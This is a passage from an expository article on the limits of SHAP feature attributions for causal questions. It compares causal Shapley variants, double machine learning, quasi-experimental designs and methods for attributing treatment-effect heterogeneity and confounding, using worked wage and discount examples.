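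Günther, Szabados and colleagues proposed explanation cards in 2026 that would go further by listing the conclusions a reader can and cannot draw. The cards are meant for people who receive an explanation of a single prediction, but the idea would also suit a research paper. A card for the student survey could state that the ranking shows which answers the model used to predict reported happiness, but not whether better relationships would make students happier.

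Verhagen recommends choosing the set of algorithms before the analysis, registering that choice publicly and reporting how well every model fits. Otherwise, a researcher with five equally accurate models could publish only the one whose ranking supports her theory.

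## Which methods can answer the causal question?

An analyst who wants to know how a degree affects wages has two alternatives to ordinary SHAP. She can add a causal diagram to the Shapley calculation, or she can estimate the effect of the degree alone instead of ranking all the features. The second is usually the better choice, because most causal versions of SHAP still explain a model's predictions rather than wages themselves.

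### Causes before effects

Ordinary Shapley values average over every order in which the features can join. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, average only over orders in which known causes join before their effects:

φⱼ = Σ w(order) × [v(features up to and including j) − v(features before j)].

The weight w is zero for any feature order that puts an effect before its cause, and equal for all the others. The payoff v is the same as in conditional SHAP. The values still add up to the prediction minus the baseline, but they no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom, so two features that carry the same information can get different credit. If one of them determines the other, the analyst may want all the credit to go to the cause.

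An analyst can use asymmetric SHAP values without a complete causal graph. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. They required only that age, sex, race and native country be added before the other eight features, a condition that one order in 495 meets. Sex had fairly low importance under conditional SHAP but the highest under asymmetric SHAP, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, and was now always added before them.

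Sex is a favourable case, since few things could affect both a person's sex and their income. For most features, the conditional payoff also includes confounding. *Causal Shapley Values* therefore keeps every order and changes the payoff to

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Here "do" means setting the features in the world, not just in the program's inputs. Setting someone's degree also changes the city feature if the degree would lead them to move, but not if degree and city are related only because something else causes both.

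Unlike person C's marginal values of +3 dollars for degree and +0.5 for city, the asymmetric and causal values depend on what connects the two features:

| Why degree and city go together | Asymmetric values (degree, city) | Causal values (degree, city) |
|---|---|---|
| growing up in a city leads to degrees | 2, 1.5 | 2.5, 1 |
| degrees lead people to move to cities | 3.5, 0 | 3.25, 0.25 |
| something unmeasured causes both | 2.75, 0.75 | 3, 0.5 |

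In the second row, setting "degree" first raises the payoff from 14.5 to 18 dollars, because all graduates live in the city. Setting it after "city" raises the payoff from 15 to 18. The average increase is 3.25, of which 3 is a direct effect on the prediction and 0.25 is an indirect effect through city. In the third row, the asymmetric method has no causal order, so it uses the ordinary conditional values.

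To calculate causal Shapley values, the analyst has to sort the features into groups and put the groups in causal order. For each group, she must also say whether its features are related because they affect one another or because they share a cause. She may be unsure about some of these choices. Bucur, in *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, mentions a study of socioeconomic conditions and the spread of COVID-19 that handled this uncertainty by considering three plausible partial graphs.

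*Causal Shapley Values* applies the method to bike rentals in Washington, D.C., on one day in October 2012 and one in December 2012. Both days were about 13°C, which is low for October and high for December, and their predictions were similar. Marginal SHAP values explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. The asymmetric values attributed the predictions mostly to the season, and the causal values attributed them to both season and temperature.

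Asymmetric values can also change abruptly. Suppose a model predicts 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When the prediction is 1, each feature gets 0.25. If the analyst adds an arrow of zero strength from the first feature to the second, the data, the model and the causal values stay the same, but the asymmetric values become 0 and 0.5.

*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2020) assigns credit to the arrows of the graph instead of the features. Suppose C lives in the city only because of the degree, and compare C with A, who has no degree and lives outside the city. The arrow from degree to the prediction gets 6 dollars. The arrows from degree to city and from city to the prediction each get 2 dollars, because the same 2 dollars pass through both. The method shows the direct and indirect routes separately, but it requires the entire graph.

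### Explaining wages instead of predictions

All three methods explain f, so if f is wrong about causes, their explanations are too. Suppose parents' contacts account for the whole wage pattern, and neither a degree nor living in a city affects anyone's pay. C's causal Shapley values must still add up to 3.5 dollars, because C's prediction is that far above the baseline.

The *do-Shapley* method replaces the prediction with the outcome, so the payoff is E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)]. In this example, every do-Shapley value is correctly zero. The same change removes the misleading role of carbohydrates in the breakfast example from Martin and Haufe.

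The analyst needs to know much more to calculate do-Shapley values. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) assumes that she knows the graph, that every combination of values can occur, and that the data and graph together determine the payoff for every subset of features. Some confounders may be unmeasured, as long as the payoffs can still be determined. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) shows that she can verify this last condition by checking each feature separately, so eight features need eight checks instead of one for each of their 256 subsets. She still has to supply the graph. The wage data also violate the assumption that every combination of values can occur, since no graduate lives outside the city.

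A school-leaver needs to know the total effect of a degree, which even a correct do-Shapley value does not measure. If degrees lead people to move to cities and the wage formula is causally right, the total effect is 7 dollars, but C's do-Shapley value for degree is 3.25 dollars. The do-Shapley value is smaller because it is measured from an average that already includes graduates, and because the credit for moving is split between degree and city.

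### Learning the graph, or intervening on its arrows

Newer methods are meant to reduce what the analyst has to know. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) learns the graph from the data with the PC algorithm. The algorithm starts with a line between every pair of variables, removes a line if the two are independent given some set of the others, and then works out the direction of as many of the remaining lines as it can. A second algorithm estimates how strongly each feature affects the outcome. *Causal SHAP* then multiplies each feature's Shapley value by that feature's share of the total causal strength and rescales the results to add up to the prediction minus the baseline.

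In one simulation, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and make people drink more coffee, but coffee itself has no effect on the risk. KernelSHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, and Causal SHAP gave it zero. Causal SHAP is designed to give a causal strength of zero to any feature with no causal path to the outcome, so it will score coffee at zero once the algorithm has found the right graph.

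On real data, the improvement was too small to mean much. The test added features in order of importance and measured how well the model could tell patients from other people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 and conditional SHAP 0.8589. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP scored 0.6271 and KernelSHAP 0.6263. The standard deviations over five runs were about 0.02. Features that predict well raise the score on this test whether or not they are causes.

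The weighting is questionable too. Suppose degree and city were unrelated, with effects of 6 and 2 dollars, and C's SHAP values were 3 and 0.5. Those values would already reflect the causal effects. Multiplying them by 0.75 and 0.25 and rescaling gives 3.32 and 0.18, which makes degree look 18 times as important as city instead of six times.

More fundamentally, the data may not determine the graph, as with the upbringing and moving stories in the wage example. Ng and colleagues average the effects over the graphs that fit, which could mix two incompatible stories. They also assume there are no hidden variables, an assumption few surveys could meet.

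Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, take the graph as given and intervene on one arrow at a time. They object that asymmetric values always add a cause before its effects, so the cause can't share the credit for interactions between them. Their method, DAG-SHAP, adds arrows instead of features, and a feature's value is the sum of the values of the arrows that leave it. The degree's direct arrow to the prediction can then be added after the city's, which lets the degree share the credit for an interaction between the two. In the additive wage model, DAG-SHAP gives the same values as the asymmetric method because there are no interactions.

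Sun and colleagues argue for DAG-SHAP with an example in which X₁ affects X₂ and the outcome is the larger of the two. The method assigns 1.5 to X₁ and 0.5 to X₂. However, the calculation starts from a baseline of zero for both features while letting the random part of X₂ average 0.5. If that part is also zero in the baseline, each feature gets 1, and the example no longer shows that X₁ deserves more credit.

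Sun and colleagues also tested DAG-SHAP on American wage data from the 1970s, using IQ, education and years with the current employer to predict weekly income. With a neural network, DAG-SHAP's average error was 0.08, compared with 0.27 for marginal SHAP and 0.52 for causal Shapley values. But they had to construct the "correct" answers themselves, by splitting each feature into copies with one outgoing arrow each, calculating asymmetric causal values for the copies and adding them up. This benchmark treats every arrow separately, as DAG-SHAP does, so the test shows that the method estimates its own target well. They say their goal is to explain individual predictions rather than to estimate causal effects in a population.

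### Double machine learning

If the analyst knows enough about the causes to defend one of these graphs, she can usually estimate the effect she cares about directly. *Double machine learning* uses flexible models for this but doesn't interpret them. Dillon and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest, W, from the confounders, C. Call its prediction e(C).
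2. Train another model to predict the outcome, Y, from the same confounders. Call its prediction m(C).
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual value, and regress what is left of the outcome on what is left of the feature.

If the effect is the same for everyone, the estimate is

θ = Σ (W − e(C)) × (Y − m(C)) / Σ (W − e(C))².

In the story where growing up in a city leads to degrees, city is the only confounder. Two-thirds of city residents have a degree, and their average wage is 16 dollars. The calculation is:

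| Person | Degree | Predicted from city | Left over | Wage | Predicted from city | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 12 | 16 | −4 |
| C | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | 18 | 16 | +2 |
| D | 1 | 0.67 | +0.33 | 18 | 16 | +2 |

The products of the leftovers add up to 4, and the squares of the degree leftovers add up to 0.67. Dividing the first sum by the second gives a θ of 6 dollars. A contributes nothing, because there is no graduate from outside the city to compare A with. A partial dependence curve would have used an invented wage for such a graduate.

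With real data, each person's predictions should come from models trained on other people. Otherwise, overfitted models leave too little of the feature and the outcome unexplained. The method also protects against the bias that regularisation causes, because small errors in the two models enter θ only multiplied by each other or squared, and so barely affect it.

The analyst still has to choose the confounders. As with a partial dependence curve, including a mediator removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

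Dillon and colleagues applied double machine learning to two of the features whose SHAP values were misleading. For advertising, they controlled for the other seven features and found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). This is correct, and the method could find it because the dataset contains all of advertising's confounders.

For discounts, the same procedure estimated a large negative effect, although the true effect is small and positive. The hidden confounder is customers' need for the product. After the models remove everything the measured features can predict, the remaining variation in discounts still reflects the sales staff's judgement of that need. An analyst without access to the simulation would have no warning of this error and might conclude that discounts drive customers away.

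### When a confounder is hidden

A different source of data can solve this problem, but a better algorithm can't. In an experiment, the company would offer discounts at random, so customers with large and small discounts would need the product equally on average. Where an experiment is impossible, Dillon and colleagues suggest looking for partial randomness.

An *instrument* changes the feature and affects the outcome only through that feature. For example, a company could email randomly chosen customers encouraging them to try a new tool. If the email raises the share who try the tool by 10 percentage points and the renewal rate by 2 points, then trying the tool raises the renewal rate by 20 points among the customers whom the email persuaded. The calculation fails if the email also reminds people to renew.

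*Difference-in-differences* suits a policy that reaches some groups before others. The analyst compares the change in outcomes in groups the policy has reached with the change in groups it hasn't. This removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that without the policy their outcomes would have changed by the same amount.

A *regression discontinuity* uses a sharp cut-off. If customers qualify for a discount once their revenue passes $5,000 a month, those just above and just below that figure should be otherwise similar, so comparing them gives an estimate of the discount's effect. That estimate may not apply to customers far from the cut-off.

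When none of these designs is available, an analyst can use a *sensitivity analysis* to calculate how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Suppose an analyst estimates that a degree adds 6 dollars an hour but worries that parents' contacts explain some of that. If contacts add 10 dollars an hour and are 30 percentage points more common among graduates than among otherwise similar people, they account for 3 of the 6 dollars. The gap would have to be 60 points to explain the whole estimate. Readers can't learn the size of the gap from the data, but they can judge whether 60 points is plausible.

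### Explaining differences between people's effects

After someone has estimated a causal effect, SHAP can describe how the effect varies. The analyst applies SHAP to a model that predicts effects rather than outcomes. In the earlier example of office and trade jobs, suppose the predicted changes of +6 and −6 dollars are true causal effects. The SHAP value for "office" is then +6 dollars, which is the whole difference between C's effect and the average effect of zero. In the explanation of C's predicted wage, by contrast, degree and job each had a SHAP value of 1.50 dollars.

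A *causal forest* is one way to estimate such effects. It uses the same leftovers as double machine learning, but lets the effect be a function τ of a person's characteristics, X. Leaving out a penalty for complexity, it looks for the τ that minimises the average of

[(Y − m(X)) − (W − e(X)) × τ(X)]².

Rehill and Biddle (2023), in *Transparency Challenges in Policy Evaluation with Causal Machine Learning*, fitted a causal forest to 15,360 people in an Australian household survey. They controlled for 34 characteristics that a person's education could not have affected, mostly related to family background. They estimated that an extra year of education raises income by $5,753 on average, with a standard error of $316. They caution that key confounders are probably missing, and they use the study mainly to test ways of explaining such models.

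The SHAP values indicated larger effects of education for men, middle-aged people and people whose parents had high-status jobs, but they don't show why these groups seem to gain more. Even an experiment that assigned years of education at random would not have assigned parents' jobs, so the larger effect for people whose parents had high-status jobs may be due to where they live or which schools they attended.

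Rehill and Biddle also doubt that SHAP suits causal forests. The forest determines which people to compare and how to weight them, and a separate calculation then estimates the effects. A SHAP plot of the estimated effects doesn't explain the models used to remove confounding. It can still help find mistakes, for example when a variable that education affects ranks among the most influential.

The importance of each characteristic is also an estimate, and *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke, 2026) provides tests and confidence intervals for it. The value assigned to a set of characteristics is the average treatment effect among people who share them. In simulations, the test rarely gave false positives, but it often missed real differences in small samples.

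They applied it to 597 people in a randomised COVID-19 vaccine trial, all of whom had been infected before. Of the six characteristics, only country and the level of antibodies before vaccination had a Shapley importance clearly above zero. The vaccine raised antibodies more in people who started with fewer. Because the trial assigned the vaccine at random, it gives much better evidence about differences in effects than the Australian survey does. But the trial did not assign people to countries, and Morzywołek and colleagues suggest that the differences between countries may come from which variant people had caught earlier.

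As with ordinary SHAP, correlated characteristics share credit, so Morzywołek and colleagues warn that a characteristic closely correlated with many others can have an importance near zero.

### Finding out which variables confound

SHAP can also show which measured variables made an unadjusted comparison misleading. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, use the confounding that remains after adjusting for a set of variables as the payoff:

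v(S) = −(average difference after adjusting for S − average effect after adjusting for everything).

The values add up to the total confounding in the raw comparison. In the story where city childhoods lead to degrees, graduates earn 7 dollars more than non-graduates and the effect of a degree is 6 dollars, so the confounding is 1 dollar, all of it attributed to city.

SHAP can't answer this question if the analyst applies it to one of the usual models:

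| What SHAP explains | What a variable's value describes |
|---|---|
| the predicted chance of having a degree | who gets a degree |
| the predicted wage | who has a high predicted wage |
| the estimated effect of a degree | who gains more or less from one |
| the confounding in the raw comparison | which variables distort the comparison |

For example, a variable that raises everyone's wage by the same amount, with or without a degree, doesn't change the effect of a degree, so it gets no credit in the third row. But if it also makes people more likely to get a degree, it is a confounder and gets credit in the fourth row.

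Brockschmidt and colleagues simulated data with 17 variables, five of them confounders. Over ten runs, their method ranked those five highest and gave the others values close to zero. It also gave values close to zero for a randomised HIV trial, as it should, and found the confounders they created by altering the trial's data. In a study of heart catheters in intensive care, it identified a score for how ill patients were as an important confounder, but not a meaningless patient number included as a check.

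The method treats the estimate that adjusts for every measured variable as the truth, so it can't find a confounder that nobody measured. In the subscription data, it could not identify customers' need for the product as the reason the discount estimate is wrong. It would also be misleading if the measured variables included a mediator, because it would count part of the real effect as confounding. So the analyst has to decide which variables to adjust for before running the method.
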